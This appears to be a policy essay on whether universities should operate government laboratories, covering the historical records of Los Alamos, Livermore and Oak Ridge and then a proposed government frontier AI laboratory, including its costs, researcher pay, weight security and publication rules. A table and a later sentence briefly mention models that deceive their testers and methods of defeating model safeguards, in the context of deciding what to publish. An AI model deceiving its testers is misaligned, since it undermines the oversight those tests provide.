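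| Laboratory and type of link | University of California | Other institutions | University of California's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos: faculty with joint publications | 333 | 1,215 | 22% |
| Los Alamos: people with affiliation agreements | 176 | 664 | 21% |
| Los Alamos: research assistants | 49 | 600 | 8% |
| Livermore: "interactions" with faculty | 223 | 129 | 63% |
| Livermore: "interactions" with other researchers | 97 | 696 | 12% |

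The committee estimated that the University of California accounted for 34 percent of Livermore's interactions, but the counts it published give 28 percent, or 320 out of 1,145. It warned that nobody had defined an "interaction", which might mean anything from a conversation to a shared experiment. Some of the joint publications at Los Alamos might also have been classified reports that no outsider could read.

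Gold's committee concluded that existing collaborations could continue under any operator. That seems right, since most of the counted partners were outside the University of California, but the university's contract may still have made a difference. More than a fifth of the professors who published with Los Alamos came from the University of California, even though it is in another state. The university is so large that it would have had a substantial share anyway, but its contract also paid for joint projects with its campuses.

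Distance from campuses seems to have mattered too. The University of California Academic Senate reported in 1989 that the university accounted for about 40 percent of Livermore's research collaborations but only about 10 percent of what Los Alamos spent on collaborating with universities. The two laboratories had the same operator, but Livermore was close to several campuses, and most of the Davis campus's applied science department was based there. Livermore also had stricter entry rules, requiring a badge for every visitor, whereas people could enter the general site at Los Alamos without one.

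A company ran Oak Ridge, but the laboratory had close links with the University of Tennessee, about 25 miles away in Knoxville. Gold's committee found that about a dozen tenured professors held joint appointments under a programme for distinguished scientists. Almost half the faculty in departments such as physics, chemistry, geology and computer science worked with the laboratory. The university ran its whole graduate programme in biomedical science from Oak Ridge. At Livermore and Los Alamos, few scientists had joint appointments or spent much time on a University of California campus.

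Argonne, which the University of Chicago ran, estimated in the late 1980s that more than 2,000 faculty and students took part in its programmes each year. Malcolm Jendresen's committee thought that Oak Ridge, which a company ran, appeared to have "equally strong" ties to universities.

The University of California had much closer ties with its unclassified laboratory at Berkeley than with Los Alamos and Livermore. The Berkeley laboratory's director and almost all its division directors were Berkeley professors, and a few hundred faculty members led the research. The same university ran all three laboratories, so the choice of operator cannot explain the difference.

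Gold's committee inferred that the security fence was the main obstacle to collaboration. Where a laboratory kept its classified programmes physically separate, professors could hold joint appointments and laboratory scientists could teach. Collaboration was much harder at Los Alamos and Livermore, where classified and unclassified work shared buildings and programmes. Few of their facilities were outside the fence, so even professors doing unclassified research, and any students with them, might need an escort.

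This explanation fits the evidence better than the operator's identity does. Berkeley and Oak Ridge both had close university ties despite having different kinds of operator, and Los Alamos's ties were very different from Berkeley's even though the two had the same operator. The Berkeley laboratory's location next to its campus may also have contributed, as may the State of Tennessee's help in paying for the joint appointments at Oak Ridge. But Livermore is only about ten miles farther from Berkeley than Oak Ridge is from Knoxville, so distance is unlikely to explain much of the gap between Livermore and Oak Ridge. Equivalent figures for Sandia would be a useful test, because it had both a company operator and a fence, but the committee gave none.

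### MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins

Protests against the Vietnam War forced other universities to decide whether to keep their military laboratories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had two large ones. The Instrumentation Laboratory, close to its campus, had designed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft and was working on guidance for the Navy's Poseidon missile. Lincoln Laboratory, in a suburb, worked on radar, communications and air defence.

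After large demonstrations in 1969, MIT announced in 1970 that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory but keep Lincoln Laboratory. The Instrumentation Laboratory took the name of its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and became an independent non-profit organisation in 1973. This ended MIT's responsibility for the work, but the Navy remained a major sponsor, and Draper's engineers went on to design guidance for its Trident missiles. MIT graduate students continued to do research at Draper through fellowships. Lincoln remains part of MIT and does research mainly for the Department of Defense.

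Stanford founded the Stanford Research Institute in 1946 to do research under contract. In April 1969 students occupied an electronics laboratory on campus for nine days to protest military research. Many of them wanted Stanford to keep the institute and stop its war-related work. The trustees instead cut Stanford's ties with it, and it became independent in 1970. It continued to do military research and later changed its name to SRI International. The separation ended Stanford's power to restrict the institute's research. It took few scientists away from teaching, because most of the institute's researchers were employees rather than professors.

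Johns Hopkins kept its Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which has worked for the Navy since the Second World War. The laboratory's staff teach many of the university's part-time engineering courses. It is now a university affiliated research center, the Department of Defense's category for long-term research at universities. According to the Congressional Research Service, these centers resemble FFRDCs but have more freedom to compete for contracts and must have education as part of their mission. The University of California's weapons laboratories had no comparable duty to educate students. The Department of Defense must approve all work at its FFRDCs before a contract is signed, whereas the sponsoring military service or agency oversees a university center.

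Draper and the Stanford Research Institute kept their military sponsors after separating from their universities, which suggests that an established laboratory does not need a university's name to survive. But both already had experienced staff, equipment and a record of successful projects. A new laboratory without these might depend more on a university's reputation to recruit its first scientists. Draper's survival is also weak evidence about a laboratory that has never had a university, because Draper's staff and students could continue much as they had before the separation.

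### Why the comparison is weak

Simple measures of output mostly reflect the kind of work a laboratory does. Argonne has about 3,800 employees and publishes roughly 1,700 peer-reviewed articles a year, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. That is about 450 articles per thousand employees, compared with about 130 at Livermore in 2010. Both laboratories had a university among their operators. The figures come from different years and may not count papers in the same way, but most of the gap must come from differences in the work. Nearly 8,000 scientists use Argonne's facilities for open research each year, while many of Livermore's staff work on weapons and cannot publish their research.

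Rankings have the same problem. Los Alamos ranked second to Oak Ridge among five DOE laboratories in the number of materials science papers published in 2012. The ranking, which the National Research Council got from a division leader at Los Alamos, did not adjust for the number of scientists at each laboratory. Oak Ridge's first place is also not evidence for company management, because a non-profit partnership of the University of Tennessee and Battelle had been running it since 2000.

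The government also chose operators to suit the work. It gave Sandia to AT&T because it wanted manufacturing experience, and Oak Ridge to Union Carbide partly because the company already had managers and offices there. Lilienthal was worried that the commission's research might become too academic. If Sandia's scientists had published fewer papers than those at Los Alamos, the reason could have been Sandia's engineering mission as easily as its company operator. The University of California made the two groups of laboratories even less alike by giving up Sandia and keeping the work it considered more suitable for a university.

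Economists who studied the laboratories' patents also found too few laboratories, and too little change at each one, to draw strong conclusions about how the laboratories should be organised. *Privatizing R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 1999) found that DOE's laboratories had caught up with universities in patents per dollar of research after Congress encouraged them to commercialise their inventions in the 1980s. Other inventors continued to cite the laboratories' patents as often as before, or slightly more, while citations to university patents fell.

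They did find that laboratories which had changed contractors were quicker to commercialise their inventions. They thought resistance to exclusive licences was probably weakest at those laboratories. Faster commercialisation may be a benefit of replacing an operator, but it does not show which kind of operator is better, and a laboratory can produce excellent science without many patents.

The NBER's *Stimulating Commercialization in Government Laboratories* presents case studies of two laboratories that differed in more than their operator. Livermore, a weapons laboratory near San Francisco, was run by a university. The other, in the Idaho desert, was run by a company and got most of its money from DOE's environmental clean-up programme. Anyone comparing their success with patents would have to separate the effect of the operator from those of the location, the sponsor and the work.

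A stronger test would follow similar laboratories for several years before and after some of them changed operators. It would compare who accepted jobs, who left, how outside experts rated the research, and whether scientists could safely disagree with official policy.

### Universities the government still chooses

DOE still chooses universities to run laboratories that do mainly open research. In July 2026 it renewed its contract with UChicago Argonne, the company through which the University of Chicago manages Argonne. The new contract runs for five years from 1 October 2026.

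Another university group won a competition earlier that year to run the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia with about 759 employees. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contract* (2026) names the winner as SURATech, which combines an association of south-eastern universities with Virginia Tech. SURATech took over on 1 June, and good performance could extend its five-year contract by up to 15 years. SURATech's four major subcontractors include Honeywell, whose subsidiary has run Sandia since 2017.

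These decisions show that DOE still considers universities capable operators, but they are not independent evidence that universities perform better. DOE has also been willing to use companies in the weapons programme, and Sandia has not had a university operator for 77 years.

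## Whether a university could staff and run a government frontier AI laboratory

A university could probably manage a government frontier AI laboratory under the kind of contract DOE already uses. It would struggle to staff one at the salaries national laboratories now offer, because companies employ most of the people who build the best models and pay them several times as much. The government could afford to close much of the pay gap, but its contracting rules are an obstacle.

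A university-run government AI laboratory would divide responsibilities roughly as Los Alamos did before 2006. The government would own or lease the computers and would own the models, including their weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The university would employ the researchers and manage their work under a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) contract, and the laboratory would probably be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The University of California still runs its unclassified Berkeley laboratory this way. Under *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, it supplies "intellectual leadership and management expertise" and can earn up to $10.9 million a year, on estimated costs of about $1.23 billion.

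### What government ownership would solve

The usual objection to universities building frontier models is that they cannot afford the computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Governments, universities and mixed projects held the rest. The total computing power of public-sector clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for private ones. One more year at those rates would cut the public share to about 14 percent. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025.

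No university could match what the leading developers spend. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Clawdbytes (2026), an AI news digest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion.

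A GOCO contract relieves the university of this cost. *Subpart 970.31—Contract Cost Principles and Procedures*, part of DOE's contracting regulations, describes such contracts as "totally financed by DOE advance payments", with government-provided facilities. The university would need to invest very little of its own money.

Congress would then have to pay for the computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI pointed out that the leading developers were not using much of the world's AI computing power, so a government with enough money could probably buy or lease a large cluster. It also expected those developers' share to grow, which would make a late start more expensive.

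### The pay gap

The available figures measure different things, but the gap between companies and laboratories is too large for the definitions to explain.

| Employer | Amount per person per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | $1.28 million | Average cost of all staff, including stock and benefits |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.5 million | Average stock award only |
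| Livermore, machine learning research engineer, 2026 | Up to $222,564 | Salary |
| Livermore, machine learning postdoctoral researcher, 2026 | $138,480 | Salary |

*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost it an average of $106,920 each per month. That average covers all employees, and researchers probably cost more. The OpenAI figure, which Fortune (2026) took from the Wall Street Journal, also covers the whole company, which had about 4,000 employees. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory salaries come from job advertisements, one for research engineers and the other, *Machine Learning*, for recent PhDs.

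Stock accounts for most of the difference. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its 5,300 employees in that quarter, of which $1.1 billion was stock, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. The other $600 million comes to about $450,000 a year per employee in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. A government laboratory could conceivably pay that much in cash, but it has no shares to give, so its staff could not become rich if the laboratory succeeded.

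Universities have the same problem. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. The study measures publishing scientists, so it may miss people whose employers keep their work secret.

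The academics a new laboratory would most want are also the most likely to leave academia. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, a comment in the journal Nature, say that academia is already losing out, and cite a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. According to a summary in Briefly's *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future*, the comment also cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which young and highly cited researchers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares an extreme group with an ordinary one, so it does not mean that most young researchers leave.

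### Whether the federal pay cap binds a university

Federal law limits how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. The limit was $671,000 for 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* (Shire and Buchanan, 2026) uses the official index of employment costs to calculate a limit of $695,000 for 2026. A contractor may pay an employee more, but it has to cover the excess from other funds.

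The cap appears to apply to a university that runs a laboratory for DOE. The rule *915.404-4760 Contracts with educational institutions* puts such contracts under part 970 of DOE's regulations, which also governs other laboratory operators. Part 970 applies the federal cost principles "regardless of entity type" and, for allowable pay, refers to the clause that contains the cap. A laboratory belonging to another department would come under different contracting rules, so its lawyers would have to check whether the cap applies there.

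The University of California could not cover much of the excess from its fee. If a researcher cost $1.28 million and the government reimbursed $695,000, the university would have to pay the remaining $588,000 or so. The entire maximum yearly fee for the Berkeley laboratory would cover that shortfall for 18 researchers. A profitable company could subsidise its laboratory staff for a while if it wanted the government's goodwill, as AT&T did when it ran Sandia without a fee. A public university would find it hard to justify spending tuition or state money this way.

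The law lets the head of an agency make exceptions and approve higher reimbursement for scientists, engineers and other specialists when the government needs it to keep access to their skills. Shire and Buchanan call these exceptions "narrowly targeted", which suggests they would suit a few dozen leading researchers better than a whole laboratory.

The laboratories' ordinary pay scales limit most staff's pay more than the cap does. Livermore's advertised maximum for a machine learning research engineer is less than a third of the cap. DOE approves an operator's pay policies and the total available for raises, and a federal official must approve individual pay above a threshold. These approvals can take months, but AI companies hire much faster. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced she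 was leaving. Within days, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

### What 1,000 researchers would cost

Paying company rates would add about $1 billion a year to the cost of a laboratory with 1,000 researchers. This estimate uses a national laboratory salary of $200,000, near the middle of the upper grade in a 2026 advertisement from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Benefits and payroll taxes, assumed to be 40 percent of salary, bring the total to $280,000. The company rate is Anthropic's average, which already includes those costs.

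The cost of a frontier training run is harder to estimate, because companies rarely publish it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation, says building an industry-scale model from scratch can cost "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". The figure comes from its proposal for a new FFRDC, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The table uses $500 million for one run, and OpenAI's $50 billion for a year of computing.

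| Pay level | Cost per researcher | Cost of 1,000 | As a share of a $500 million run | As a share of $50 billion of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | $280,000 | $280 million | 56% | 0.6% |
| Federal cap | $695,000 | $695 million | 139% | 1.4% |
| Anthropic average | $1.28 million | $1.28 billion | 257% | 2.6% |

Company pay looks high compared with the cost of a single training run but low compared with a year's computing budget. The yearly budget is the better comparison because a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and the training that follows the main run. But OpenAI's budget includes the cost of serving its customers, which a government laboratory might not have. If the laboratory needed only $10 billion of computing a year, the extra $1 billion for company pay would equal about 10 percent of its computing bill.

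A government that could afford the computers could therefore afford the people. Spending $10 billion on computing and then saving $1 billion by hiring less capable researchers would make little sense. But Congress may find the computers easier to defend than the salaries, because the public would learn that a state university was using federal funds to pay 1,000 people more than a million dollars each, while its professors earned a fraction of that.

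### What universities have built

Switzerland has tried something close to this on a small scale. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open language model. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text.

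Those two figures give a rough cost. A common rule estimates the arithmetic in a training run as six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip performed 300 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take about 5.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $17.5 million, not counting salaries, experiments or the smaller version. OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 averages about that much every three hours.

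Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi's government founded in 2019, has built models of similar size. Its K2 Think, also from September 2025, has 32 billion parameters and did well for its size on competition mathematics, but its developers started from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. A few months later the university released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that its researchers trained from scratch.

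Academic teams can evidently complete a large training run on computers that somebody else pays for, but none of these models matched the best commercial systems of its time. A computing gap of this size would hold back any team. Nobody has given a university team $10 billion of computing, so we don't know how much of the deficit would remain if one had it. Companies also have engineers who have already repaired a failing run on tens of thousands of chips, and much of what they know is unpublished.

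### The national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

DOE's laboratories already do a lot of AI research, mostly applying AI to science. Their main programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that these two weapons laboratories will lead 13 projects under the $5 billion programme, in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The DOE Office of Science's *Advances In AI for Science* (2026) describes MAG-GPT, a project that combines language models with a curated dataset on magnetic materials. DOE says MAG-GPT makes targeted searches for new materials more than 100 times faster.

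A laboratory can do this kind of work without training a frontier model. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. A 2025 law gave DOE $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models", slightly more than OpenAI expected to spend on computing each day of 2026.

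The laboratories would still bring a frontier project decades of scientific data, though much of it is not in a form a model can learn from. Their computers can simulate nuclear reactions and failing materials in detail that few others can match. CSIS argues that such data matter because companies are running short of good training data. The laboratories also have long experience running large computers.

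Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, thinks the government should build on these partnerships. In his notes on a Vanderbilt University proposal for publicly owned AI, he argues that training frontier models in parallel to compete with the largest companies "just makes no sense" and is very expensive even for a government. He adds that DOE's supercomputing programmes have succeeded by relying heavily on contractors. His objection applies to any government frontier laboratory, whoever runs it. A government might still want one if it did not trust companies to build the most dangerous systems or expected them to withhold their best models.

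### Managing the work

A computing cluster could become outdated while the laboratory was being set up. FAS finds that recent FFRDCs took roughly 12 to 18 months from public notice to full operation. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that rate, a cluster that matched the world's best on the day of the notice could have a quarter of the leader's performance 18 months later.

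That delay is the government's choice and would affect any operator. In 1943 the Army and the University of California went from a first outline to a formal contract in only 82 days. Purchasing might also be less of a problem than it seems, because the government would own the computers and could order the chips itself, leaving the university to buy smaller items. The university would need to be careful even with those, because a scandal over small purchases contributed to the University of California losing sole control of Los Alamos.

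Securing the weights would be harder. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. CSIS calls unreleased weights high-value targets for foreign governments and says OpenAI has reported breaches by people seeking details of its models. Each new partner in a shared network gives intruders another way in, and an open campus would be an especially easy one. Los Alamos and Livermore keep their most sensitive work on closed networks behind fences, so a university can operate under such rules, though the Wen Ho Lee case and the missing hard drives show that it can also fail.

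Strict security would shrink the pool of recruits. US security clearances normally require citizenship, and Akcigit and colleagues found that industry increasingly attracts foreign-born AI researchers. A fully classified laboratory would exclude many of the people it most needed, whatever salary it offered.

A university and the government would need to agree on new liability terms. The government used to bear most of the financial risk at the weapons laboratories, and the University of California's current contract for the Berkeley laboratory caps the university's liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government also indemnifies DOE's contractors for nuclear accidents. A university would be unwise to take charge of a frontier model without similar protection, since a stolen or malfunctioning system could do damage far exceeding the management fee. But generous protection would weaken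 the university's financial incentive to be careful.

University administrators have never managed anything of this size. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about 40 times the yearly cost used to set the Berkeley laboratory's fee. The university could recruit managers from AI companies, but the researchers' pay cap would apply to them too. Or it could partner with a company, as the University of California did with Bechtel. But the companies best qualified to run a frontier cluster sell AI or computing themselves, so they would have a commercial interest in what the government's laboratory built and learned.

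FAS cites a panel of experts who thought FFRDCs work best when the sponsor decides only what research it wants and the laboratory decides how to do it. That division suits a university, which has little experience of running a production line to someone else's specification. The division would be hard to maintain at a frontier AI laboratory, because decisions about how to train a model, such as which data to use and which abilities to encourage, help determine what it can do, and officials would want a say in them.

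### How 1943 was different

The government turned to a university in 1943 because universities employed the physicists it needed. Oppenheimer and Lawrence were both Berkeley professors, and many of the people they recruited came from other campuses. The Army employed the scientists through a university, which let them keep working for a kind of employer they already knew.

The same reasoning now favours a company. CSIS contrasts frontier AI, which private firms have driven, with nuclear weapons, space exploration and the internet, which the military did much to develop. A researcher leaving Anthropic or OpenAI for a university would give up a familiar employer and most of their income.

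Groves competed for staff mainly with other war projects, which also depended on the government and offered no one the chance to get rich. No company could sell an atomic bomb, and only the government could pay for the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. AI companies can sell their models and raise money from investors, so they can outbid a government laboratory for the same people.

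A government could remove the competition by forbidding private companies to train frontier models, or by taking them over. A university might then inherit an existing workforce, as Western Electric did at Sandia in 1949, but it would still have to persuade those people to stay. At Los Alamos and Livermore, changes to pensions and other benefits were enough to cause lasting resentment. A researcher whose yearly pay fell from more than $1 million to $200,000 would have a much stronger reason to leave, and could go abroad or into a business the ban did not cover.

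The job is also bigger now. Los Alamos soon outgrew the Army's early estimates, but a small group of well-chosen physicists could start work while the laboratory grew. A new AI laboratory would begin several years and many billions of dollars behind its competitors.

### What might make up for lower pay

Some researchers would accept less money for the right work. FAS argues that many senior people in industry feel constrained by commercial priorities and would welcome the chance to do and publish basic research. It says many top researchers have been seeking university posts despite drastically lower salaries, but gives no numbers. The employment data show talent moving the other way. Both could be true, and a laboratory of 1,000 people would need only a minority of researchers. But the FFRDC that FAS proposes would mainly study and test companies' models, and could publish much of what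 it learned. A laboratory with secret frontier models could not offer the same freedom to publish.

In another FAS study, people involved in hiring at the national laboratories said that interesting science, flexibility and stable employment could partly make up for lower pay. Weapons scientists had also talked more about research problems and equipment than about money. But those scientists were usually comparing a laboratory with a university or an ordinary engineering firm, not with an employer offering stock worth $1.5 million a year.

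Lockwood doubts that a public mission makes AI staff cheaper. Responding to the Vanderbilt proposal's hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", he said there was no such thing in AI. He says he believes in the mission more than most people in large technology companies do, but thinks talent will keep leaving the government until it offers competitive pay as well as a clear purpose and a culture that supports its best people. AI companies also use a sense of mission to recruit, a kind of competition that the arms companies physicists avoided in the 1940s offered little of. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic tries in its prospectus to present itself as having a great purpose while sounding as normal as possible.

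High pay does not always keep researchers either. Kabir reports that a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She had wanted a more focused job, and The Information reported that she would work at OpenAI on using AI to improve AI. People who already have enough money may choose the most interesting problem, so a government laboratory has a chance of recruiting them if its problems are good enough. But most who move still seem to choose another company.

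Scarce computing power is probably the best attraction a government could offer researchers. Academics with good ideas often cannot test them at full scale, and researchers at companies have to compete with paying customers for the same chips. A laboratory with a large cluster and no customers could promise each team more computing power than it would get elsewhere. The laboratory would have to keep that promise every year, though, and public clusters have grown more slowly than private ones throughout the period Epoch has compared.

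AI could also make staffing easier. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's central business plan as having its AI systems build better ones. If AI did most of the research, a laboratory would need fewer people and more computing, which is easier for a government to buy. However, Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so automation has not yet reduced its demand for staff. The best AI systems for doing research would also belong to the companies, which could keep them for their own use or charge heavily for them.

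If a few people directed thousands of AI systems, companies would probably pay those few even more than they do now. But the university would have to attract perhaps 50 exceptional people instead of 1,000. Raising their pay from the federal cap to Anthropic's current average would cost about $29 million a year. Pay exceptions for 50 named scientists are also much closer to what the law already allows.

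## Whether a university would make a government AI laboratory more open or more trusted

Putting a university in charge would do little by itself to make a government AI laboratory more open, because the government would still decide what was secret. It might lead the public to trust the laboratory somewhat more, but the University of Michigan has lost local goodwill over a computing centre it plans to build with Los Alamos. A university would need specific rights in its contract before it could honestly vouch for the laboratory's work, and the government would have to give up some control to grant them.

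### Campus rules on secret research

American universities usually expect to publish what their researchers find, and some refuse secret work altogether. Syracuse University's *Classified or Proprietary Research* bars projects that restrict publication, partly because students need to use the work in their theses. Iowa State University's *Restrictions on Reporting Research Results* allows classified projects only in very rare cases, and only if the president, the provost and the vice-president for research all agree.

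The University of Michigan has changed its rules on research contracts several times. *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs* (Rohde, 2026) recounts that in 1968 the regents and faculty senate barred contracts whose specific purpose was to "destroy human life or incapacitate human beings". The regents dropped that ban in April 1987, according to the student newspaper (Lincoln, 1987). Under the current policy, *Openness in Research and Publications Restrictions*, the vice-president for research decides case by case whether a sponsor may approve articles in advance or delay them by more than 180 days.

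The University of California also allows exceptions. Its *Academic Policy* (2011) makes a contract normally unacceptable if the sponsor has the final decision on what to publish, but chancellors and some other senior officials can waive the rule. An older manual chapter, *Performance of Classified Research*, which the university now describes as largely obsolete, shows how little the campus rules affected the weapons laboratories. The president's office monitored secret Department of Defense work on the campuses but had no such role at Los Alamos and Livermore, whose security programmes reported directly to DOE. A university could run an AI laboratory in the same way, off campus and under separate rules, but the campus tradition of openness would then give the laboratory's staff no right to publish.

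Unclassified research can still be subject to export controls. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even within the United States. Universities mostly avoid the problem because the rules exempt published information and basic research that the researchers are free to publish. A laboratory that let its sponsor block publication could lose the exemption, and would then need licences for some of its foreign staff and students.

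This would affect AI more than most fields. Zwetsloot, Dunham and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, estimated that about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related subjects at American universities were foreign nationals. The share may have changed since, but even a much lower one would leave many of a university's students unable to work in its AI laboratory.

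### What the laboratory could publish

Government ownership would let officials keep more information secret. The executive order on classification covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Officials therefore cannot ordinarily classify a model that a company builds with its own money, but they could classify almost anything a government-owned laboratory produced if they thought its release would damage national security.

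No law says which parts of AI research should be secret, so the contract or a classification guide would have to do so. A reasonable division might be:

| Work | Could be published | Probably secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Small models built for research | The laboratory's best models |
| Training methods | General techniques, especially those already known outside | Details that give the laboratory an advantage, such as its choice of data |
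| Safety findings | Evidence that a model deceived its testers, and how they found out | Working ways to defeat a model's safeguards, at least until staff fix them |
| Evaluations | Overall results and the design of the tests | Test questions about building weapons, and the model's answers |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the model weights because of the risk of theft, and CSIS also counts unreleased training data as a high-value target. Safety findings are the best candidates for publication, because other developers could use them to avoid the same failures.

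Physically separating secret work from open work helped some national laboratories collaborate with universities, but this would be harder at a government AI laboratory. A chemist at a weapons laboratory can often do publishable research without seeing a warhead design, whereas a researcher studying why a model deceives people may need to examine its weights. The laboratory could let outsiders send questions to a model without letting them copy it, or give them a smaller model whose weights they could study. Both would help, but some failures may appear only in the largest models, and some may be detectable only by examining the weights.

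A university operator would probably argue for more publication than a company with products to protect would. That is an advantage, but a non-profit research institute would have it too.

### Would the public trust a university more?

More Americans express confidence in universities than in technology companies, but the difference depends heavily on party. In a June 2025 Gallup poll, 42 percent of Americans said they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in higher education, including 61 percent of Democrats but only 26 percent of Republicans. About a quarter of Americans said the same of large technology companies in Gallup's 2025 polling on institutions.

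The federal government polls worse, although the question is different. In September 2025 the Pew Research Center asked how often people could trust the government in Washington "to do what is right", and 17 percent said "just about always" or "most of the time". The figure was 26 percent among Republicans and 9 percent among Democrats, including people who lean toward each party.

A university's name might therefore reassure Democrats about a government laboratory under a Republican administration, while doing little for Republicans. But people asked about higher education may be thinking of tuition fees or campus politics, and someone who trusts a university to teach chemistry might not trust it to run a secret AI project. A better survey would describe the same laboratory to everyone, vary only the operator's name, and ask whether people would believe the laboratory's safety reports.

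### Michigan's computing centre

The University of Michigan is learning how a partnership with a weapons laboratory affects its reputation. In December 2024 Michigan and Los Alamos announced a research computing centre, which the university now plans to build in Ypsilanti Township, a few miles from its Ann Arbor campus. Michigan would not operate Los Alamos, so the project does not test the GOCO model, but the university would lend its name, land and credit to work it could not see.

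The centre would cost $1.25 billion. The University of Michigan has published this breakdown of the funding:

- **Los Alamos:** $300 million
- **The university, directly:** $220 million
- **Financing the university would arrange:** $630 million
- **The State of Michigan:** $100 million

The university would provide or arrange 68 percent of the money. The published plan includes a federal building of 240,000 square feet, or 83 percent of the floor space, for work that includes classified research, and an academic building of about 50,000 square feet for open research. Los Alamos would be a tenant, so its rent might repay some of the borrowing.

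But the federal money is uncertain. *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) reports that the university's president, Domenico Grasso, told a member of Congress that Los Alamos had not committed any funds. A Los Alamos spokesperson said the classified centre was not in NNSA's budget plans for future years. Michigan's regents still approved $785 million for construction, by 7 votes to 1, on 19 November 2026.

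The university's publicity emphasises medicine, clean energy and cybersecurity. Postcards to residents insisted that the project was "NOT a commercial data center" (Gault, 2026, *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn’t Really a Data Center*). Steve Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, was franker in an interview, saying that its main purpose was to continue Los Alamos's classified work, including research on nuclear weapons (Epperson, 2026, *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*). A laboratory spokesperson said this would include research related to plutonium pits (Salem, 2026, *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research*).

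Many residents object to the building whatever its purpose. It would start with 50 megawatts of power and could grow to 100, at which point it might use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day. In April 2026 the local utility authority voted for a 12-month pause on committing water to data centres, and the university threatened legal action. The university says it will pay for its own electrical substation, take no water from the nearby Huron River and keep about 80 percent of the main site green. The electricians' union supports the project because of the 300 construction jobs.

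Other complaints are about the university's conduct. It is exempt from local zoning rules and pays no property tax, and the township's lawyer argues that it has stretched its constitutional independence too far. Defenders of university laboratories value that independence because it could protect scientists from the government, but in Ypsilanti it lets the university overrule an elected township board. Paul Brown, the only regent to vote no, said the university had failed to talk properly with the people most affected. *University of Michigan's Ypsilanti Township computing center plans meet with anger* (Allnutt, 2026) reported "enormous distrust" after a town hall in September. People who attend such meetings are likely to be angrier than their neighbours, but the township board has also voted to oppose the project.

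Students and faculty have objected mainly to the weapons work. More than 700 employees, faculty and students signed a petition to cancel the centre, according to Planet Detroit's *Lawmakers introduce bill to cancel $100 million University of Michigan data center*. Organisers from the graduate student workers' union want to stop it "completely", wherever the university puts it. The petition shows organised opposition, but Michigan would need a ballot like California's to find out what most of its professors think.

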